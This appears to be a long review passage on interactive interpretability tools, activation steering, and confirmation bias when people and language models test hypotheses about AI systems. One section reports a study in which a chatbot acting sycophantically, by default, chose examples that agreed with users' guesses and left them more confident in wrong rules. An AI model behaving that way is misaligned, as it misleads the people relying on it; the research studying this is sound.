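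The models differed in how neatly their dimensions matched recognisable qualities. In the clearest version, one slider changed a shape's size, another its rotation and so on, because the researchers had built the model that way. In an ordinary autoencoder (the kind without the sparsity requirement), each slider changed several things at once. A third kind of model, a variational autoencoder, fell in between. Fifteen online participants tried all three models with simple shapes, and another fifteen tried all three with curves. These are the average shares of targets they completed:

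| | Tangled dimensions | Partly separated | One quality per slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Curves | 34% | 63% | 83% |

The gap between the first and last columns is large and statistically clear for both. The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits, where people completed 38% of targets with an ordinary autoencoder and 73% with a model that had a separate control for choosing the digit.

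A likely reason for the difference is how well people understood the sliders. In a smaller study, ten students thought aloud as they worked with the digits, and they could label the sliders themselves. For the model with the digit control, different people often wrote similar labels for the same slider, such as "rotation" and "rotate". For the ordinary autoencoder, few could think of any. Those who didn't understand the sliders moved them one after another while watching the similarity score, and one said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

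People could complete some targets by this kind of trial and error, so the completion rate doesn't measure knowledge alone. Ross and colleagues also didn't give the same test to people who had moved the sliders and people who had studied examples. In a second task, participants looked at fixed examples and guessed whether one dimension was low, medium or high. They sometimes scored better with the tangled model. For curves, when the examples were sorted into groups, they got 81% right with the tangled model and 65% with the clear one. Participants said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the dimension meant. This shows that the task was a poor test of understanding, but not that people learn less from fixed examples.

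Even the clear model had an interaction like the one in the loan formula. The curves came from

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

where z₃ is the height of the waves and z₄ determines how close together they are. When z₃ is near zero, moving z₄ has no visible effect. Giving every component a correct name would not spare users from having to test combinations.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

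Some controls let users change what the model infers about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the activations of Llama 2, Meta's openly released chatbot model, contained information about a user's age, gender, education and social class. They trained small classifiers to predict these attributes from the activations and built a dashboard that shows the current guesses beside the conversation. The user can change a guess, for instance by setting gender to male, and have the chatbot answer again. The dashboard makes this change by adding a vector to the activations.

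The researchers first checked that the directions had an effect. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each question under opposite settings. Another language model then tried to match each answer to its setting. It succeeded for 117 of the 120 questions, where guessing would give about 60.

This test also compared two sets of classifiers. One was slightly better at reading the attributes, but steering with its directions succeeded for only 105 questions, compared with 117 for the other set. A direction that detects information in the activations well is therefore not always the best one for changing how the model uses that information.

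Nineteen people then used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. At other points they tried it without the dashboard or without its controls. Many changed the settings just to see what would happen, and nearly half found biased responses. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set social class to low and got an eight-day trip. Three noticed longer or more detailed answers when gender was set to male. The researchers hadn't expected the shortened holiday, which suggests that letting many people experiment freely can reveal faults the designers wouldn't think to test for.

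Such a discovery may not reflect how the chatbot treats users in normal conversations. Setting an attribute pushes the chatbot's guess about the user to complete certainty, which may never happen otherwise. The shorter holiday shows that the chatbot can treat people this way, but the effect might be weaker or absent for a real user with little money. Mentioning a low income in the conversation, preferably over several runs, would help users find out.

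After six exchanges, the dashboard's guesses about age, gender and education matched what participants had reported 78% of the time. Over all exchanges, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). But a wrong guess could still explain the chatbot's answers. When one man kept getting suggestions for dresses, the dashboard showed that the chatbot's activations marked him as female.

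Participants liked the dashboard and wanted to keep its controls, with an average rating of 6 out of 7. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict how a setting would change a new answer, so it is unknown whether participants learned more from the controls than they would have from a list of the same examples.

### Ratings, and whether people can tell

The other user studies of steering also did not test what people learned. Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students who had done some research on language models. The students spent 20 minutes finding the component most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their own. On average, they rated the steering view 4.58 out of 5 and their willingness to use the tool again 4.67. The researchers did not report a score for whether the components the students chose were good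 ones, or compare the full tool with a version that lacked steering.

The study by Diallo and colleagues is much larger, but it answers a different question, since its participants never moved a slider or predicted what one would do. The researchers steered a Llama 3 model towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, and 190 people rated the resulting texts for emotional intensity and comprehensibility. Moderate steering, at a strength of about 0.15, reliably made the emotion stronger while the text remained understandable. The effect was large for disgust and fear but slight for surprise. These results still matter for interface design because users can't learn from a change they don't notice, and a slider for surprise might leave them thinking nothing had happened.

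Mallavarapu and Gu had 16 participants revise short texts with DimSteer's sliders and with ordinary prompts. All of them found the sliders less mentally demanding, and tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 with prompts. Participants also generally felt that the labels described the changes accurately. But when asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, their median answer was 4.5 out of 7, which was not significantly above the midpoint. These ratings are impressions rather than measurements, but most participants compared the texts before and after each change.

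*Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compares several ways to control steering, including a slider from −100 to 100 and a version that adjusts automatically to the user's messages. It measures how well the replies fit users' preferences and what users think of each design. Like DimSteer, it aims to improve the model's output, so there was little reason in either study to test whether people understood the model.

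### When an internal edit is good evidence

Suppose a user suppresses the "woman" component and the label changes from "nurse" to "doctor". This is evidence that the component was necessary for "nurse" in that picture, with everything else left unchanged. If adding the component while the model processes a picture of a male doctor produces "nurse", that is evidence that the component is sufficient. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, because something else, such as the word "nurse" written across the picture, might produce the same label whoever the picture shows.

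A changed label is also a crude sign of what a component does. In an invented picture, "woman" adds 7 points to the lead of "nurse" over "doctor", and "hospital corridor" adds 4. What the user sees depends on how big the lead was to begin with:

| Lead of "nurse" | Remove "woman" | Remove "corridor" | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | doctor | doctor | doctor |
| 10 | nurse | nurse | doctor |

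With a lead of 3, removing either component corrects the label. A user who tries the corridor first may blame the background and never discover that gender has a larger effect. With a lead of 10, removing either one alone doesn't change the label, so the user may conclude that neither matters. Watching the scores as well as the label would prevent both mistakes, unless the components interacted.

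Moving a slider often does nothing. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier work on CLIP in which only about 10–15% of components had a meaningful effect when researchers steered them. A component that has no effect isn't a useful control, but the model may still use the same concept through other components.

#### Side effects

Three participants in the SemanticLens study worried that changing one component might disturb others. The two-activation model shows how this can happen. Removing "woman" lowered the first activation from 3.8 to 2, while the weight of "hospital" stayed at 2. But if a later part of the model uses the first activation to estimate how hospital-like a picture is, its estimate will now be much lower. The label might change for that reason, and the user would wrongly attribute the whole effect to gender.

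In language models the side effects can be severe. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested a steering tool that automatically picks components to produce a requested style, such as humorous or formal. They gave two Llama models 171 exam questions from many subjects. The smaller model answered 66% correctly when the prompt simply requested the style, and 46% when the tool steered the model. The larger model fell from 87% to 73%. Steering produced more of the requested style than prompting, but the answers were less coherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar loss of coherence, with a score of 49.3 for steering and about 88 for prompting, and notes that steered models often lost track of the user's request.

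A user who turns up "humour" and gets jokes may not notice that the model has also become worse at arithmetic. One participant in the SemanticLens study suggested that the interface show a score for how much an edit affects the model's performance on other tasks.

#### Unusual activations and wrong labels

An edit can also push a model into a state that no real input would produce, like the loan applicant who works full-time but earns nothing. Doubling an activation of 3.3 may take it above every value the component normally reaches. Adding a direction can move the activations much further from their normal values. DimSteer multiplies each direction by the length of the current activations, and its sliders run from −1.5 to 1.5. At either end, the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the original activations. If the two are at right angles, the result is about 1.8 times as long as the original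 (√(1 + 1.5²)). The model's output in that state may reveal little about how it normally uses the direction.

Removing a component can also create an odd combination, such as a picture that plainly shows a woman but has no activation for "woman". Moving the slider in small steps helps. If the score changes steadily as the slider moves from 3.3 to 3, 2.5 and 2, the component probably matters in the normal range. If the score doesn't change until the far end, the user may only have found the point at which the model breaks down.

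None of this shows that the label is right. The component called "woman" might respond to long hair, and suppressing it would still correct the picture. Users can test this by changing the input, for instance to pictures of women with short hair and men with long hair, and seeing when the component becomes active. In the SemanticLens study, four participants found the written descriptions confusing, while seven valued the example pictures. Example pictures let people check a label for themselves, but if every woman in them has long hair, people still can't tell which feature the component responds to.

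#### A random edit for comparison

Some edits would change the output in any direction because they disturb the model. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) recommends an equally large edit in a random direction as a control. For the picture in SemanticLens, removing "woman" subtracts 3.3v, so the control would subtract a random vector of the same length, preferably many times with different directions. If "nurse" turned into "doctor" in half of these runs, the original result would be very little evidence about gender. Neuronpedia users could run this control by entering their own random direction.

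This test is fairly easy to pass. With 2,304 activations, the typical overlap between a random direction and any one component is only about 1/√2304, or 2%, so most random edits will miss whatever the model is using, and almost any real component might have more effect. A harder test is to remove other components that are about as active in the same picture, such as "lab coat" or "corridor". If only removing "woman" changes the label, and does so in many pictures of different women, the user has a much better reason to believe that the model relies on gender.

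## Which tests people choose when they probe a model

People who probe a model don't spread their tests evenly. In the experiments, they favoured highlighted words in hotel reviews, excluded features in search settings, and suppressed the internal components they suspected. These choices could reflect confirmation bias, which psychologists have studied for decades with number rules and similar puzzles. There is much less evidence that it affects people who probe AI models, and most of it comes from those puzzles.

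*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) lists twenty biases known from psychology that could distort how people read the rules a learning program finds in data, but notes that these biases still had to be studied in machine learning itself. One is a tendency to pay too much attention to a percentage and too little to the number of cases behind it. For example, people may prefer a rule about films that is right 90% of the time to one that is right 80% of the time, even if the second rests on ten times as many films. Someone who types three reviews into a classifier and gets "fake" each time could make the same mistake, because the 100% rate rests on only three cases.

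### Looking for bias in image search

The most detailed study of how people choose their probes is *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 23 people to look for harmful bias in Google Images while thinking aloud. Participants first searched for five things that the researchers expected to produce skewed results, including a librarian, a thug and a wedding, and then made up their own searches. Over the next two weeks, 22 of them submitted 160 reports of possible bias on any platform, 86 from deliberate searching and 74 from what they noticed during everyday use.

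Most participants tested for bias where their own experience led them to expect it. One tried "gamer" after talking with a partner about how few women are in the gaming community. Another searched for a maid because of the film *The Help*, in which Black women work as maids. These are positive tests, since each participant picked a case where they expected a skewed result.

Fourteen participants also compared results to make sense of what they saw, and some of them ran extra searches as a test. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood" to see how the pictures differed. Others followed "nagging" with searches such as "man nagging", but still couldn't get pictures of men who nag. Finding such pictures could have weakened their suspicion.

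Five participants expected bias and found it, but another five expected bias and were surprised by the results. One of the surprised participants searched for "cooks" and "cooking", expecting to see mostly women at home, but decided that the pictures fitted no stereotype.

The evidence for confirmation bias is a short passage in the paper's discussion. Some participants searched for a term because they expected a certain bias, then concluded, with little or no evidence, that they had been right. DeVos and colleagues suggest that strong preconceptions may have led these people into confirmation bias. They don't say how often this happened. Unlike psychologists who ask people to guess a hidden number rule, they had no answer key for scoring each conclusion as right or wrong, because whether a page of wedding photographs is biased depends partly on what the viewer thinks it should show.

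Other mistakes are easier to identify. Some participants who noticed one or two pictures of a certain type of person concluded that the group was underrepresented, while others concluded that it was represented well enough. Seven people treated the search results as evidence about the world rather than about the search engine. One of them saw mostly women in the results for a job and inferred that women dominate the field.

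### Writing prompts around a single case

People writing instructions for a chatbot also probe the model each time they change the prompt and read the new replies. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise do this. Participants tried changes opportunistically rather than systematically, and tended to generalise too far from what they saw. *Botender* (2025), which presents a tool for online communities that design their own bots, cites earlier research on a similar habit, in which people focus on fixing the prompt for one situation and fail to check what the bot does in others.

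Suppose a shopkeeper adds the instruction "apologise and offer a refund if a customer complains" to her chatbot. She tests it only with a complaint about a broken kettle, and the bot apologises and offers a refund. She never tries a customer asking how long the kettle takes to boil, so she doesn't discover that the bot now offers refunds to everyone. Her one test was positive, meaning it used a case where the instruction should apply, and the fault appears only when a customer isn't complaining.

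Her mistake leaves her with a false belief about the bot, but it isn't necessarily confirmation bias. She had no theory to defend and may have stopped when her immediate problem went away.

Data scientists have more practice at probing models. *What Did My AI Learn?*, by Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, describes how data scientists develop mental models of what an AI system does, and presents AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that handle images and text. Its framework treats this work as sensemaking, in which people gradually build an account from examples. The framework is useful for describing the process, but to show that people prefer evidence that confirms their beliefs, researchers would have to compare the tests people ran with the tests they could have run.

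### Other reasons for the same tests

Positive tests can be a sensible way to look for faults when a user only wants an example to report. Suppose 2% of all search terms produce badly skewed pictures, but 40% of the terms she suspects do. If she tests ten suspected terms, she has a 99% chance of finding at least one bad case (1 − 0.6¹⁰), compared with 18% for ten terms drawn at random (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

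Her ten searches are useful for finding a fault, but they are a poor way to estimate how common it is. About four of them would produce skewed pictures, and if she treated the ten as a fair sample, she might conclude that the search engine gets 40% of all terms wrong.

DeVos and colleagues also encouraged their participants to search this way. They asked for harmful results, so looking for terms with balanced results would have meant ignoring the instructions. They started with five examples and paid $5 for each diary report, up to $30.

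Many users want a better result more than they want to understand the system. Twelve of the participants described working around bias, for example by typing "Indian wedding" or "lesbian wedding" to get the pictures they wanted. Such a search may solve the user's problem, but it reveals little about how the search engine handles "wedding". *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that users who examine a system together may have no explicit or consistent goal. Without knowing what a test was for, a researcher can't say whether it was a poor choice.

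The interface also affects which tests people choose. Google's suggested searches led some participants to terms they might not have tried, and one looked more closely at "nagging" because "wife" kept appearing among the suggestions. Image results appear in a grid, which makes it easy to notice that most of the people pictured look alike. The pattern would be harder to see in a system that shows one answer at a time, so its users might look for different faults.

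An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people a review classifier whose rule the researchers know. The researchers would tell half of the participants that it probably reacts to mentions of family and the other half that it probably reacts to exclamation marks. Both hunches would be wrong. Everyone would use the same interface, earn money only for describing the rule correctly, and write down the result they expected before each test. Participants would show confirmation bias if they dismissed results against their hunch but accepted equally strong results for it.

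### When a chatbot chooses the examples

People can now ask an AI assistant to suggest tests, so the assistant's choices matter as well as their own. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines a simple version of this with a variant of Wason's number task, in which the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with whatever the user believes.

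The 557 online participants had to discover a rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but 2, 4, 6 also fits narrower rules, such as "numbers that go up by two". Participants told a chatbot their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then gave them another set that fitted the true rule, and they answered again. There were three rounds, so participants had seen three sets by their final answer.

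The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat, and the researchers varied its instructions. In one group, it chose sets that fitted the participant's stated guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for "increases by two". In another, it chose sets that contradicted the guess, such as 2, 8, 14. A third group got sets from a prepared list of random even numbers, whatever they had guessed. For a fourth, the chatbot ran the game without any special instructions about which numbers to choose. These are the results:

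| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about the numbers, and 11.8% found the rule.

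The random examples worked better than the default chatbot by 23.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 13.2 to 34.0. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, but that can't explain the gap. Even if a fifth of the group had left and everyone who left would have failed, its success rate would still be about 24%.

The smaller differences are less certain. People whose examples contradicted their guesses did not find the rule significantly more often than people whose examples fitted them (p = 0.143). They found it significantly more often than the default group only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), and the usual 95% interval for that difference just includes zero.

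The contrast was sharper for confidence, which rose when participants saw examples that fitted their guess and fell much further when the examples contradicted it, even among those who never found the rule (+10.5 compared with −15.8 points). Confidence also fell sharply with random examples, although most people still didn't find the rule. Those people had learned that their guess was wrong without working out the right one, which leaves them better off than people who were wrong and increasingly sure.

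Random examples helped more than examples chosen to contradict the guess, probably because a contradicting example only has to break the rule the participant has just stated. The set 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by two", but its numbers still rise in equal steps, so the participant may make another narrow guess. A set such as 40, 6, 18 rules out both patterns at once. If the order is random, a set of three different numbers is increasing only one time in six, so about 97% of people who see two such sets will see at least one that isn't increasing.

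Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm participants' guesses. The two chatbots' similar results support this, but only indirectly. A count of how many of the default chatbot's examples fitted each participant's guess would be more convincing.

### How agreement misleads an unbiased reasoner

The paper shows mathematically that even someone who has no bias of their own and updates their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule can be misled if they wrongly assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample.

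Suppose this person has seen 2, 4, 6 and is considering two rules, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers", with a probability of 50% each. Suppose also that one in ten sets drawn from the broader rule happens to go up by two. (The real share would be much smaller.) The person tells the chatbot the narrower rule, and the chatbot replies with 8, 10, 12. The narrower rule always produces such a set and the broader one does so only 10% of the time, so the new probability of the narrower rule is

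0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

A second example of the same kind raises it to 0.99. The person is now almost certain of a false rule, even though each step of the calculation was correct. They wrongly assumed that the chatbot would have shown them something else if the broader rule were true.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such a chatbot teaches people nothing on average. Let d₀ be the first example, and let p(h | d₀) be the probability that a person then gives to a hypothesis h. The person reports one hypothesis, h\*, chosen with these same probabilities, and the chatbot draws the next example, d₁, as if h\* were true. Averaged over everything that could happen, the new belief in h is

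Σ [p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)] × Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀)

The outer sum runs over the possible examples and each inner sum over all the hypotheses, so the two inner sums are equal and cancel. That leaves Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀), which equals p(h | d₀), the belief the person started with.

In the example, half of such people would report the narrower rule and end up 91% sure of it. The other half would report the broader one. A tenth of this second group would happen to get a set that goes up by two and also move to 91%, while the rest would get a set that rules out the narrower rule. The average belief in the narrower rule would be 0.55 × 0.91, or 50%, the same as before, so the group would be no closer to the truth even though each person had become more certain. If the examples had been drawn fairly from the true rule, 90% of these people would have dropped the narrower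 rule after one example.

The argument depends on who chose the example. The numbers 8, 10, 12 are strong evidence if they were drawn at random. But if the person had typed them into a checking program and got a "yes", the answer shouldn't have changed their mind at all, because both rules predict it. People who design their own tests at least know how they picked them, although Wason's students became confident anyway. People who ask an assistant for examples may not know how it picked them.

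The experiment is only indirect evidence about what-if interfaces, because its hidden rule belonged to a number game rather than an AI model and participants never chose a test. In a what-if tool, an assistant might suggest the input, but the model would still produce the output. A suggestion made to please the user could therefore fail to do so, as "Families will love the pool" would with the invented review classifier. The task was also brief and low-stakes, with a median completion time of 5.4 minutes and a payment of $1.10.

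### Whether language models try to refute themselves

To propose good tests, an assistant has to look for cases that could prove an idea wrong. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play a longer version of the number game. A model saw three numbers, guessed the hidden rule, proposed a new set, learned whether it fitted the rule and guessed again, for up to 45 turns. The researchers ran 80 games in each of eleven set-ups. In five, the models answered without first writing out their reasoning (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Qwen3). In the other six, they reasoned first (Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and the same three Qwen3 models).

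Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every set-up, most tests fitted the model's current guess. The ratio of tests that contradicted the guess to tests that fitted it was 0.66 for Gemini (about 40% of its tests contradicted the guess) and 0.14 for the largest Qwen3 with reasoning (about 12%). In Wason's study, the ratio was 1.79 for the students who got the rule right at their first announcement and 0.24 for the rest.

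Set-ups with more contrary tests generally succeeded more often, but other abilities mattered too. Turning on reasoning in the middle-sized Qwen3 cut its ratio from 0.72 to 0.19 but raised its success rate from 23% to 34%. The ratio measures positive testing, though Jhaveri and colleagues use it as a measure of confirmation bias. Positive testing is a poor strategy in their game because the hidden rules tend to be broad.

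Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, checked when positive testing was a mistake, using words instead of numbers. The first examples always came from a narrow part of the target category, so the natural first guess was too narrow, as it was for Wason's students. A model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", guess that the rule is "vertebrates", and have 20 turns to discover that it is "animals". Each of the 12 models played 100 such games.

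GPT-5.2-Chat found the most rules, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found 41%. Even with extended reasoning, the small models GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B found only 12% and 21%. Positive tests made up 27.3% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning. Across all the games, the odds of success with only positive tests were about one-sixtieth of the odds with no positive tests.

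The researchers then had another model classify how each guess related to the true rule. Nearly every player's guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, so their positive tests usually couldn't have refuted it. The share of tests that refuted a wrong guess ranged from 18.0% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59.2% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Contrary tests were not enough if the model never thought of the right kind of rule. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about the spelling of the words, such as that they all began with the same letter. A user who was stuck like this would also need a better idea of what the rule might be. The best models of December 2026 are considerably stronger than any in the two studies, so the success rates are probably out of date for current assistants.

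### Passing tests from one model to another

Models can also benefit from choosing their own tests. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three kinds of hidden system to work out: short programs that turn a list of numbers into one number, rules for generating strings of letters, and equations for how much a buyer values different goods. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

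GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples when it only saw randomly chosen inputs and outputs, even if it was given a hundred. It did better when it started with ten examples and could then choose up to 50 queries of its own. In one case, its guess was that a system produced some As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. It tested strings that followed this pattern and strings that broke it, such as one with too few Cs.

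The researchers then gave a second copy of GPT-4o the queries the first had chosen, along with the answers, as in the yoked experiments with people. The second copy did worse than the first on all three kinds of system. Llama did little or no better with GPT-4o's queries than with random examples, but it did better when it chose its own. This fits Markant and Gureckis's idea that a test is most useful to whoever had the hypothesis it was designed to check.

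However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing queries, because the copy that chose them also wrote an analysis along the way, while the other copy received only the data. In a separate comparison, letting GPT-4o analyse its evidence freely before choosing queries raised its score from 43.4 to 50.8 for programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 for letter strings. Some of the benefit of choosing may therefore have come from the written analysis. When an assistant suggests probes to a person, this is a reason to explain what each probe is meant to rule out as well as listing inputs and outputs.

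### Remedies and their measured effects

#### Asking for contrary cases

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under "Think-in-Opposites", the model must pick one property of its last test and create a new test with the opposite property. Under "Dual-Goal", it must find two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. Each test then gets the answer "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so neither result looks like a failure.

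The paper reports that the instructions raised success from 42% to 56% on average. Those figures match the averages for the six set-ups with reasoning. The published results for the other five are less encouraging:

| Average success | No special instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

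Think-in-Opposites helped both groups, although the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning stayed at 6%. Looking for two rules made the models without reasoning worse on average, perhaps because they couldn't keep track of both. More contrary testing can't fully explain the gains, because with Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% while its ratio of contrary tests barely changed (0.36 to 0.37).

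The researchers also trained models to behave this way without the instruction. The trained models did better on a different puzzle, in which the player must work out which objects set off a machine.

A what-if tool could give its users similar advice. Someone who suspects that the review classifier reacts to families, and has just tried "My wife loved the pool", would look for a property to reverse. Replacing the wife with a guest travelling alone gives "I loved the pool". The classifier still labels the review "fake", which is evidence against the family idea. But the user has to reverse the right property. Changing "loved" to "hated" would also produce "fake", but it wouldn't test the idea because the review would still mention a wife. The gains for language models don't show how often people would choose the right property.

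#### Showing cases the user didn't choose

Random examples had the largest effect in the experiment by Batista and Griffiths, with five times the success rate of the default chatbot. But those examples were chosen only from sets that fitted the rule, which was that all three numbers be even. If the numbers had been picked without regard to the rule, about seven sets in eight would have broken it.

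A what-if tool can find tests that expose a user's mistaken idea about a model, without knowing the model's rule or relying on the user to think of the right counterexample. Suppose the user thinks the model labels reviews "fake" when they mention a family. The tool can run the model on a large collection of real reviews and show the user a random few of those labelled "fake". If many of them don't mention a family, the user will soon see that the idea is too narrow. To test whether the idea is too broad, the tool can look for reviews that mention a family but are labelled "genuine".

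Other people are another source of unfamiliar cases. Lam, Gordon and colleagues point out in *End-User Audits* (2022) that an expert audit can cover only the hypotheses the experts think to test. They built a system that helps people without technical training form hypotheses about a model, gather evidence and report what they find. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, a group of laypeople who used it on Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is, found the problems experts already knew about and some new ones. This shows that involving more people can find more problems, but not that any one of them tested their own ideas more fairly.

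*Botender* proposes a more targeted method called case-based provocations. These show a community specific cases its bot might have to handle, so that members think beyond the one they have been editing for. A single suggested case, in which a customer had no complaint, might have helped the shopkeeper with the refund instruction avoid the mistake.

#### Writing down a prediction first

A user who records the expected output before running a test will find it harder to explain away a surprise afterwards. In the nearest measurement, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o describe its current hypothesis before choosing queries, and its scores rose by 4.0 to 4.5 points out of 100 for the three kinds of system. When it wrote the hypothesis as a computer program instead, its score for hidden programs fell from 43.4 to 19.2.

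For people, the evidence is less direct. In the hotel review study by Arora and colleagues, all participants guessed the model's label before seeing it, so the study had no comparison group that made no predictions. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, everyone stated a hypothesis and their confidence in it each round, but this did not protect the people using the default chatbot. It may even have hurt them, because a chatbot can only tailor its examples to a guess it has seen. A safer design would let users record a prediction and see it again beside the result, without sharing it with the assistant that suggests the next test.

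The tool could also keep count of the results and report, for example, "three of three reviews, all of them in the first person", which is harder to mistake for strong evidence than "100%". Kliegr and colleagues cite psychological research in which people made fewer errors of judgment with frequencies than with percentages. Pointing out that every review was in the first person might also lead the user to the right explanation.
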